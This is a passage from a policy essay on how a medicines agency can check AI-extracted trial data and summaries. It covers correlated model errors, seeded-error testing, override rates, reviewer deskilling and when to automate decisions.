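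But it did about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong. Suppose each person is right with probability p, independently of the other and of the AI. When the AI is right, the final answer is wrong only if both people are wrong, so the probability that it is right is 1 − (1 − p)². When the AI is wrong, the final answer is right only if both people are right, which has probability p². If p is 0.8, these probabilities are 96% and 64%. The AI in these data was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses.

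For a regulator trying to catch rare errors, a majority vote is therefore the wrong way to settle a disagreement. No third opinion is needed to decide between the physician's count of 41 dropouts and the AI's count of 14, because the source page will show which is right. Berger and colleagues' method makes more sense for judgements that can't be checked against a page, where an agency may want a more senior person to break the tie.

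### A second model

Using a second AI model as the checker would be much cheaper. The trouble is that two models may make the same mistake, in which case their agreement gives the reviewer false comfort. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

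p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims, 1% of false claims would get past both models if their errors were independent, and 4.2% would if their errors had a correlation of 0.36.

Choosing models from different developers appears to reduce shared errors only slightly. Among the 15 models that Gorbett and colleagues tested on short claims, pairing different model families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure. In the example above, that would still leave 3.3%. In the tests, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and on another measure it rose slightly. These figures came from the models' internal activity, and their written answers did worse. An agency should therefore care more about how accurate the second model is than about who made it.

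*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors with each other, so using more accurate models is not a complete answer either. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of nine models was 0.391. The number of independent votes they were worth was

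9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

One automatic check can catch errors without anyone knowing the right answer. It asks a model to judge two contradictory statements separately, for example that more patients stopped taking the tablet than the placebo, and that no more patients did. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But a model that consistently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one will pass, and Gorbett and colleagues found many shared errors of this kind.

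A second model is more useful for finding problems than for confirming that an answer is correct. If it finds a liver case that the summary omitted, the physician can look it up. If it finds nothing, the physician should still check the summary as thoroughly as before.

### Warnings and training

Teaching people about AI's mistakes may make them more suspicious of its output without making them better at telling right from wrong. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian school students eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, half of it wrong. Some students had first read a short text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it. Overall, the students accepted 52.1% of the wrong advice. Those who had read the text accepted 49% and the others 56%, a difference that could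 be due to chance. The students who had read the text also rejected 37% of the correct advice, compared with 19% in the other group. The sample was far too small to rule out a modest benefit from the text.

Other teaching has had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model during a science task. Still, the doctors in Pakistan who followed planted errors had completed 20 hours of training.

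The wording of a warning can matter. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had students classify invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Students followed its wrong advice less often when the instructions stressed its error rate rather than its accuracy. In a later experiment, however, people who had been warned still made more mistakes than people working without AI. Telling people to be sceptical of an AI's advice may even do harm. In an experiment by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, reported by the German research centre TRR 318, it did not improve people's performance and tended to worsen it.

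A warning that a tool is wrong about 1% of the time could well reassure people. It would be more useful to tell the physician which fields the tool gets wrong and what those errors look like. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, for example, a Claude model made 98 errors in 1,873 items from clinical trials, and 79 of those errors concerned the number of participants.

### An order of work

Suppose one physician has to check a completed 70-field form and a 30-sentence summary of the main gout trial. On this evidence, a reasonable order would be:

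| Step | Physician's time |
|---|---|
| 1. Before opening the AI's output, write the questions that the summary should answer and extract the ten most important values by hand | 20 minutes |
| 2. Read the warnings from an ordinary program that checks quotations, units and totals | 2 minutes |
| 3. Compare the ten values with the AI's and settle each difference at the page | 5 minutes |
| 4. Check the other 60 values beside retrieved passages, starting with participant numbers, and open the page if anything looks wrong | 45 minutes |
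| 5. Check the summary one sentence at a time, with the whole report open | 60 minutes |
| 6. Look up every question that the summary doesn't answer | 30 minutes |
| 7. Ask a second model for evidence against the summary and check what it finds | 15 minutes |

The total is about three hours. These times are estimates because most published timings come from much shorter documents. In *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, reviewers took a median of 16.4 minutes to extract data from a trial by hand, and a second reader took 8.0 minutes to verify it. The estimate for step 4 uses the passage group's 33 seconds per answer, plus about a minute for each of the ten or so correct values that the physician would wrongly doubt. The two minutes per sentence in step 5 are a guess.

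During the check, the physician should only flag errors and log the details later, because the extra typing might discourage flagging. The physician should make a judgement before seeing the AI's explanations. If a colleague is available, the best use of their time is to repeat step 1 without seeing either set of answers.

Three hours is more than the AI is likely to save on this document. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* found that AI extraction with human review took less than 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than extraction by people. The saving was smaller in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a randomised trial. People took 27.5 minutes with AI and 34.5 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The full procedure is therefore meant for pivotal documents. For an old animal study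 that supports an undisputed point, steps 2 and 4 may be enough.

A physician with only an hour for the main trial should do steps 1, 2, 3 and 6, which take 57 minutes. These steps cover the values that matter most and the most likely omissions, but leave 60 values and most of the summary unchecked. The written assessment should state what was left unchecked, so that the director knows which figures nobody has compared with the trial report. No one has tested this order of work as a whole, and an agency that adopts it would need to plant known errors to find out how many its reviewers catch.

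## Measuring whether the human check works

A manager who asks physicians to follow this order of work will get signed forms back whether or not anyone opened the trial report. To learn whether the check removes errors, the manager has to estimate how many are left after it:

errors remaining = N × q × (1 − d)

Here N is the number of AI outputs, q is the share that are wrong, and d is the detection rate.

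An AI tool that fills in 1,000 values and gets 4% wrong makes 40 errors. If reviewers catch 74% of them, as people with the whole article open did in the experiment on displays, about 10 errors remain. If they catch 40%, as people who read AI explanations did, 24 remain, but the signatures look the same in both cases.

A better tool doesn't necessarily leave fewer errors. If a new version gets only 1% of 1,000 values wrong and reviewers stop checking because it is so good, 10 errors remain, as many as before. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gets a similar result from a mathematical model of checking. A worker who weighs the time spent checking against the harm from a missed error lets errors through at a constant rate as the AI improves, until the AI is so reliable that checking is no longer worth the time. Up to that point, the improvement only makes checks shorter. The result depends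 on simple assumptions about how people search for errors, but it is a good reason not to assume that a better AI has made the finished assessments more accurate.

### When errors are rare

Most of the evidence that rare errors are easier to miss comes from visual search tasks, such as baggage screening. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When few images contained a target, people became much more reluctant to report one, although their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changed. In some studies, the share of targets missed rose from 10% to between 30% and 40%. There was no sign that radiologists and airport security officers were less affected than novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the estimated average effect may be too high.

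Adding more reviewers may not help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote among seven students missed even more. If each of three people catches an error with probability p, the majority catches it with probability

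p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. A vote makes the more common answer even more common, and here the more common answer was wrong.

A physician who sees 14 on the form and 41 in the trial report doesn't have to judge how suspicious the difference is, as they would with a possibly cancerous cell. The rarity of errors is more likely to affect whether the physician looks at the report at all. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention, which would also apply to a long form. Deciding whether "well tolerated" is a fair summary is more like the search tasks, because the physician has to set a threshold for what counts as misleading. None of these studies involved checking documents, so an agency has to measure the effect on its own staff.

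### Why the override rate misleads

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, because the tool can log it automatically. If f is the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override, then

override rate = q × d + (1 − q) × f

An override rate of 2% is consistent with very different situations:

| Outputs that are wrong | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Override rate | Errors remaining per 1,000 outputs |
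|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | All | None | 2% | 0 |
| 10% | One in five | None | 2% | 80 |
| 2% | None | About 2% | 2% | 20 |

Overrides are informative only if someone finds out whether the machine was right. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) did this with child-welfare call workers, who decided which reports of possible harm to investigate. Some of the risk scores they saw had been miscalculated, and the researchers compared these with the correct scores. The workers overrode the machine more often when its score was badly wrong, which is much better evidence that they were checking it than the total number of overrides.

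Reviewers may also doubt an output without changing anything. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. When asked how far they agreed with the AI, the experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They flagged 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. But they revised their own ratings in 21% of cases when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. A manager who counted only revisions would have concluded that the experts could barely tell wrong ratings from correct ones. This is another reason to let physicians flag a value without correcting it.

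Setting a minimum override rate would make matters worse, since reviewers could reach it by changing "about" to "approximately".

### Planting known errors

A manager can measure the detection rate by planting seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed deliberately among the AI's outputs. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend planting them in cases that someone has otherwise verified, and counting false alarms as well as misses, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. They use a standard index of how well a person tells right from wrong:

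sensitivity = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. In the experiment on displays, people with the whole article caught 74% of errors and rejected 9% of correct answers, which gives a sensitivity of about 2.0. People who read explanations caught 40% and rejected 2%, which gives about 1.8. The second group could tell correct answers from errors almost as well, but was much more willing to accept answers. An agency with that result should probably change what the tool displays before it retrains its physicians.

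The seeded errors should include every type that matters, which for the gout trial means swapped digits, figures from the placebo column, results from the wrong analysis and omissions. Omissions may be the hardest to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions. People might do better, but an agency can only find out if it seeds omissions as well as wrong numbers.

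The number of seeded errors determines how much the test can show. If reviewers miss none of n errors, the highest miss rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If reviewers catch all 60 seeded errors, their miss rate is below about 5%. If they miss one, the limit rises to nearly 8%, and the manager would need 93 errors with only one miss to bring it back to 5%. The calculation assumes that each error is a separate test, so 60 copies of the same mistake would not count as 60 tests. The result also applies only to the mix of errors in the test. To show that reviewers miss fewer than 5% of omissions, the agency needs to seed about 60 omissions and have reviewers catch them all.

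The five gout trials have 350 values in total, so at one seeded error in every 20 values, a physician would have to check four such dossiers to encounter 60 errors. An agency can reach 60 sooner by pooling a team's results, though the average may hide one reviewer who misses nearly everything. A smaller test is enough to expose a serious problem. Of 60 errors, reviewers who detect 74% would catch about 44, while those who detect 40% would catch about 24.

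### How seeding changes the reviewers

Seeding can also make people better at finding real errors. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed out the letter after each one, students found more of the real Ts and false alarms stayed rare. In a second experiment students looked for two different letters, and the benefit for each depended on how often the extra displays contained it. If an agency plants only swapped digits, its physicians may get better at noticing those but not at noticing a result from the wrong analysis.

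This benefit complicates the measurement. If the tool gets 1% of values wrong and the agency plants errors in another 5%, reviewers see six times as many errors as they otherwise would. They will probably be more alert than colleagues whose work contains no planted errors, so the agency shouldn't apply the result to those colleagues.

Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item made people even more reluctant to report a target, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that nothing was there. The tool should therefore give the physician feedback on each seeded error, caught or missed, but not on every correct value they accept. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with people who label medical images, keeping the share of cancerous cells in the real work at 20%. Raising the share among the test images from 20% to 50% reduced misses in the real work but increased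 false alarms.

Nobody has measured how regulatory reviewers react to such tests. The closest precedent is airport security, where Threat Image Projection adds a fictitious weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must take remedial training. Drug reviewers might resent similar treatment, or spend their time hunting for planted errors. It would help to announce the programme in advance, report results by team and type of error, and use individual results for training. If most physicians miss the same seeded error, the likely cause is the display or the definition of the field.

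### Taking the seeded errors out

The airport system alters only the image of the bag. Similarly, a seeded error should appear only on the reviewer's screen, while the database and the dossier keep the real output. Someone outside the review team should hold the list of seeded errors. The tool should reveal and reverse each one when the reviewer finishes the form, before anyone quotes the value, sends the company a question about it or gives it to another AI tool. It should also refuse to export the form until every error on the list has been reversed, and an ordinary program should then check the exported form against the list.

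Summaries are riskier, because a physician may paste a seeded sentence into their own draft, where the program may not recognise it. Testing summaries on dossiers the agency has already decided is safer, although reviewers will know they are being tested and will probably try harder. In either case, the list of seeded errors belongs in the audit file. Without it, a company that obtained the drafts in a lawsuit would find false figures and no explanation.

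### Reviewing a sample again

Seeded errors can only test for the kinds of mistakes somebody thought to plant. To find others, a second physician can take a random sample of finished values and extract them again from the trial report, without seeing the AI's answers or the first physician's. The two physicians then settle any differences by checking the report. Lijo recommends auditing work done without AI in the same way, because people make mistakes too and the manager needs to know whether the tool leads to more of them.

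The second review needs a larger sample because few errors should be left. If 10 of the 1,000 values are still wrong, a sample of 300 would contain about three of them. Three errors in 300 are consistent with anything from 2 to 29 per 1,000, so the manager couldn't distinguish the team that leaves 10 errors from the one that leaves 24. To show that fewer than 1% of values are wrong, the second physician would have to check about 300 and find no errors. Estimating the detection rate therefore takes less work with seeded errors, but the second review is better at finding kinds of error that nobody expected. If the agency has kept the AI's original answers, it can also use the second review's sample to estimate q. The sample should include files in which the AI flagged nothing, because those may contain errors of omission.

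### What to keep on file

An auditor who arrives a year later needs to be able to reconstruct what the reviewer saw and did:

| Record | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Check whether earlier error rates still apply |
| Prompt and field definitions | Repeat the run, and trace a repeated mistake to a vague instruction |
| Documents and passages given to the model | Distinguish a failed search from a misread page |
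| Original output and every later change | Work out which overrides were right |
| Pages opened and time spent | Find checks too quick to be real |
| The reviewer's own reasons | See what the reviewer concluded, and from which evidence |

Review time is useful mainly for spotting checks that were too fast. A physician who accepts 350 values in 20 minutes has spent about three seconds on each and cannot have compared them with the trial reports. A long review time proves little, because the physician may have left the page open while doing something else.

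The law may already require an agency to give reasons for its final decision, but an auditor also needs reasons for the important findings that led to it. For the liver cases, the physician might write, "I read all nine case histories. Six patients recovered and three were never retested, so I can't call the effect reversible." An AI could write the same note just as easily, so the auditor should compare it with the pages the physician opened.

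### Whether there is time to check

All of this takes staff, and the FDA has lost many. It dismissed about 3,500 employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some in May, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026). In November 2025, company and institution leaders complained in BioCentury's *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (2025) that the departure of experienced managers and reviewers had slowed the agency and made its advice worse. Most spoke anonymously, and they have an interest in faster reviews, but they also deal with the agency regularly. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 jobs were still open in November 2026 and quoted a lawyer who thought the shortages unlikely to end soon.

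The FDA says it is filling 1,050 positions, including reviewers, inspectors and criminal investigators, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA says it's hiring more than 1,000 new staffers*. The total doesn't show how many new staff will check AI outputs, and new reviewers will take time to learn to recognise a suspicious liver result.

A shortage of staff can be added to the formula. If reviewers have time to check only a share k of the outputs, then

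errors remaining = N × q × (1 − k × d)

Suppose a team that catches 74% of errors has time to check only 70% of the 1,000 values. The number of remaining errors rises from 10 to 19, even though each physician is as careful as before. The team can reduce the damage by checking the most important values.

AI should free some time for this, but less than its speed suggests. Lijo gives the example of two analysts writing a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the AI's draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, which would look better if only the writing were timed, but leaves both errors for someone else to correct.

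Checking also limits how much time a tool can save. When OpenAI released GDPval, a test of professional tasks, it said frontier models could do the work roughly 100 times faster than experts. In the accompanying paper, GPT-5 made the work 1.12 to 1.39 times faster when an expert reviewed every output and redid the failures. Newer models fail less often, but Lijo calculates that review time would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times even if GPT-5 had never failed.

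A manager can compare the time saved with the harm from extra errors using Lijo's break-even cost:

break-even cost per error = minutes saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors in every 100 tasks, it saves 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, for each extra error. The tool is worthwhile if an extra error takes less time than that to correct. A wrong dropout figure that the statistician notices the following week probably takes an hour. One that affects the approved label could take far more than ten, before counting any harm to patients. The same tool may therefore be worth using for old animal studies but not for the main trial.

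### Whether reviewers lose the skill

Athni also warns that reviewers who rely on AI to synthesise evidence may become worse at judging it themselves. The best measurements of such a loss come from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a Polish study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 doctors began using AI that points out possible growths. In 1,443 procedures done without the AI, the share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed.

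A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the inexperienced doctors the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no better than their first. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the final period.

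The two studies don't settle whether AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy, and reading trial reports is a different skill. Gan and Gan cite research showing that unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones, and that airline pilots who rely on automation retain manual control better than the thinking that manual flying requires. Regulators therefore have some reason to expect a larger loss of skill in reading trial reports than any loss in colonoscopy, but nobody has measured it.

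The loss would matter most when the AI fails. In an invented example, Gan and Gan compare organisations that use automated checkers of different quality and can choose how much to practise without them. With the best checker, staff catch 99.3% of errors while it works, but the organisation has no reason to practise, and staff catch 21.5% when the checker stops working. With the worst checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. These numbers come from a model's assumptions, but the incentive to skip practice is realistic, and training that starts on the day of the failure comes too late for decisions due that week.

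Other regulators set a minimum amount of practice. In the United States, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep their licence active, and anyone who falls short has to complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Operators also pass a test every year. But an agency has to record the practice as well as encourage it. The US aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, and three years later government auditors found that the regulator could not determine how often they did.

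A medicines agency could have each physician review one trial a year without AI, using a dossier with seeded errors and writing the table and summary from the source. The agency could then compare the results with those for work done with the tool. A small yearly decline would be hard to detect in one physician's results, since even a test with 100 errors and 100 correct values gives only a rough estimate, but it might show up across a whole division.

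## When a human check is not enough

Suppose a medicines agency tests its physicians by planting errors in its AI's output, and they catch only 40% of them even after the agency has changed what the tool displays and trained the physicians. The agency could stop using AI for that task, replace human approval of each output with testing and monitoring of the whole system, or let AI decide some cases outright. How much it would lose by removing the person or the AI depends partly on how well each performs alone.

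### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the alternative) / standard deviation

People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

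People working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone mainly on tasks where the AI was stronger. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people helped by the AI with 69%. At identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. If so, human checks are least effective on the tasks AI does better than people, which are the ones agencies have most reason to give it.

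Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most didn't involve generative AI. The same researchers published an update in October 2026 that covers only generative AI and pools 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), although only 171 comparisons included the AI's score by itself. AI agents found the studies and extracted the results. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage and warn that the agents may have made mistakes.

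The most useful finding for a regulator is that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that planned such a division. The newer result gives some support for having AI copy the figures and a physician appraise them, instead of having both make the same judgement, though it doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

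Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people working with AI improved more on the performance of people working alone when the AI explained its answers. But as in the experiment on displays, a good average score can hide how many wrong answers people accept.

These averages are a poor guide to copied values, because a physician can look up a dropout figure, which is not possible when judging whether a hotel review is fake. The losses are a better guide to judgements, such as which of 200 factories to inspect.

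### Using less AI, or none

A human check can do harm by making a bad system look safe, which is part of the case for using less AI. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green concluded from earlier research that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect of them.

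In one of Green's examples, a 2016 ruling, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But if a score can't change any sentences, there is no reason to use it. If it can, Green argues, the court should have looked harder at whether the program was good enough.

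Human oversight can also shift blame to people with little control over the system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. Yet the department's leaders had chosen the tool, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. A physician who approved a summary that omitted the nine liver cases could take the blame in the same way, even though managers had chosen the tool and set the number of dossiers each physician had to review.

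Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, it should have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. The agency would test the arrangement on members of the public first, then on the officials who would use it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Without good evidence that the oversight works, the agency could not use the algorithm even to assist its staff. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, in which the city council votes after a public meeting.

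This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, since it chooses the tool and is the only one that can test it on real dossiers. But Green's evidence comes largely from predictions about people, such as who will commit a crime, and it predates current language models. Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own, whereas checking a copied number against its page reference is usually easier than finding the number oneself.

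Refusing AI also means relying on people, who make mistakes too. Let h be the share of values that people get wrong without AI, with q again the AI's error rate and d the detection rate. If all errors are equally serious, using AI leaves fewer of them when

q × (1 − d) < h

In the earlier example, the AI got 4% of 1,000 values wrong (q) and the check caught 40% of those errors (d), so 24 remained. If physicians who extract the values by hand leave 30 errors, refusing AI would make the assessment worse, even though the check misses most of the AI's errors. If the AI gets 10% wrong, 60 errors remain after the same check, and the agency should go back to extraction by hand. The agency should make the same comparison for major errors alone.

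Delay harms patients as well. In the earlier example, each year the gout tablet would prevent 200,000 attacks among a million patients and cause 100 cases of liver failure. Each month of delay would therefore allow about 16,700 preventable attacks and avoid about eight cases of liver failure. If the benefit outweighs the harm, that delay is a net loss. But this supports using AI only if AI shortens the review, and saving a few hours of extraction in a ten-month review may not bring the decision forward by even a day.

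An agency can also give AI a smaller part of a task. If physicians can't find the omissions in AI summaries, the agency might use the AI only to list the pages that mention the liver, and have a physician write the summary. The list may still miss a page, but it doesn't look like a finished account of the evidence.

### Controlling the whole system

Some financial regulators now doubt that a person can usefully approve everything an AI does. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (May 2026) reported their warning that checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage generative AI. They wanted financial firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as the firms would for work done without AI. The article attributes these views to executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a global standard-setter,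 although an earlier version named Iosco, the international body for securities regulators, instead of the FSB.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, took a similar position in her 30 June speech, *Agents of change*. Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human in the loop for everything AI agents do is "unlikely to be realistic", and that finance may need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. She was talking about agents that trade and make payments, which act far faster than any drug review.

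The FSB gave a practical reason in draft guidance that month. An agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them, and as firms use more agents, people can't watch every step in real time. Regulated firms had told the Bank of England (2026) much the same at meetings in late 2025. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. Firms have a financial interest in reducing human checks, but they could still be right that people can't watch every step.

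In a medicines agency, one named official could be responsible for data extraction across all dossiers. That official would measure the error rate of each new version of the extraction tool before it went into use, have staff recheck a random sample of its output, and stop the tool if errors rose. Physicians would no longer approve every value. This partly answers Green's complaint about blame, because the person responsible for the errors would have the power to prevent them.

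However, the FSB itself moved towards more human approval in its final guidance, published on 15 October. The guidance calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based rules for when an agent must ask a person, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped a recommendation that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways".

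Rules like these work only if something other than the agent's judgement triggers them. An agent that overlooks the nine liver cases will not refer them to anyone. An ordinary program could search the trial's data file for deaths, patients who stopped treatment and liver enzymes far above normal, and send every such case to the physician, whether or not the agent had flagged it.

MSP Advisory, a consultancy, raised two other objections in its response to the draft. The first was that automated checkers may fail together with the systems they check, so it wanted the FSB to require that they fail independently. That is hard to achieve when different models share so many errors. The second was that the draft never settled who, by name, is accountable. Unless someone is named, "accountability for the whole system" could easily leave nobody accountable.

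The argument is also somewhat weaker for regulators than for banks. A supervisor can fine a bank that controls its AI badly, but a medicines agency answers to courts, auditors and legislators, who review few of its decisions and usually do so late. The agency would need testers who don't report to the team that built the tool, and it should publish their results.

The director also can't tell from good average results whether a particular dossier is one of the bad ones. An error rate of 1% across all dossiers may be excellent, but the director still has to consider the important facts about the drug before signing. System-wide control can replace a person's approval of routine values more easily than it can replace the reading needed for a particular decision.

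### Letting AI decide some cases

AI does not yet make regulatory decisions at the FDA, but officials did not rule it out in May 2026, according to Hogan Lovells. Even Green would let an algorithm decide mostly or entirely by itself if the decision needs little discretion and rigorous tests have shown that the algorithm is trustworthy. Green warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse.

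Governments already automate some approvals. In 2018 Canada's immigration department began using software to sort visitor visa applications from China and India. The software can find the most routine applicants eligible, but officers still check for other problems, such as security risks, and only they can refuse a visa. Under a 2018 EU regulation, visitors who don't need a visa can receive a travel authorisation automatically if a check against databases and risk rules finds nothing of concern. Otherwise an official looks at the application.

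Automated decisions are fast, and they can be more consistent than people's. In the early 2000s, one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Drug reviews are probably more consistent, because teams write them and senior staff read them, but two applicants with equally good evidence can still get different answers. When software applies one rule to everyone, the answer doesn't depend on which reviewer gets the file.

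Software also repeats its mistakes. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt calculated many welfare recipients' supposed debts by spreading their annual income evenly across the year, even if they had worked for only part of it. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The scheme used software to apply a bad rule on a huge scale and did not involve a language model.

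Suppose an agency handles 10,000 minor applications a year. People get 2% wrong, which is 200 errors, and the number changes little from year to year. An AI makes no errors in most years, but each year there is a one in twenty chance of a fault that makes it decide a fifth of the cases wrongly. It averages 100 errors a year, but makes 2,000 in a year when the fault occurs.

Audits can limit the damage. If a share s of the decisions are wrong and an auditor rechecks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

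1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If a software fault makes a fifth of decisions wrong, rechecking 20 decisions a month has a 99% chance of exposing it in the first month, after about 170 wrong decisions. The agency can then stop the software and search its logs for every case the fault affected. It could hardly do that for 200 unrelated human errors. But if the fault affects only one case in 200, the same audit has about a 10% chance of finding it each month, and the agency would have to recheck about 600 cases for a 95% chance. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error.

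Appeals are a weaker safeguard. As Green points out, they put the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, and many of these people lack the knowledge or money to appeal. In medicines regulation, appeals also miss wrong approvals, because the company has no reason to challenge them. Canada protects visa applicants by letting software approve applications but never refuse them. The same rule for new drugs would let software wrongly approve a drug, which is more dangerous than wrongly refusing one.

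The loss of an answerable person is harder to make up for. A named official can answer for the rule, the tests and the choice to keep the software running. But if a company asks why its application was refused, that official can only explain how the system works, because nobody considered the case. This may be acceptable when the reason is a missing form, but it would be much less so when the refusal ends years of work on a drug, and some countries' laws would not allow it.

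### When each choice is reasonable

An agency should stop using AI for a task if the errors left after checking do more harm than the errors people would make without it. It should also stop if it can't measure the remaining errors and a mistake could cause irreversible harm. Summarising side effects from a new drug's main trial could well be such a task until reviewers show that they can find the omissions. The agency can try again when the tool or the display improves, provided it repeats the test.

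Testing and monitoring can replace approval of each output when there are many similar outputs, each has a source, and someone can correct a mistake before it affects a decision. The agency must know the tool's error rate on its own dossiers, remeasure it whenever the model changes, and give a named official the power to stop its use. Values extracted from old animal studies on an undisputed point would qualify, but unusual findings should still go to a person.

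Automated decisions need stricter conditions. The law must allow them, the case must not require weighing harm against benefit, and the agency must be able to reverse a wrong decision before it does serious damage. Auditors have to recheck approvals as well as refusals, and a person should decide any appeal by starting again from the documents. Asking a company for a missing test report would meet these conditions. Accepting notice of a manufacturer's new address might also meet them, because European companies can already make some such minor changes and tell the regulator afterwards.

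If reviewers keep missing errors in the AI's account of the gout tablet's main trial, a physician has to read the trial report. Approving the tablet is not nearly urgent enough to justify skipping that step. Automating the address changes would free a little time for it. If there are still too few physicians, the agency should take longer to review the tablet.
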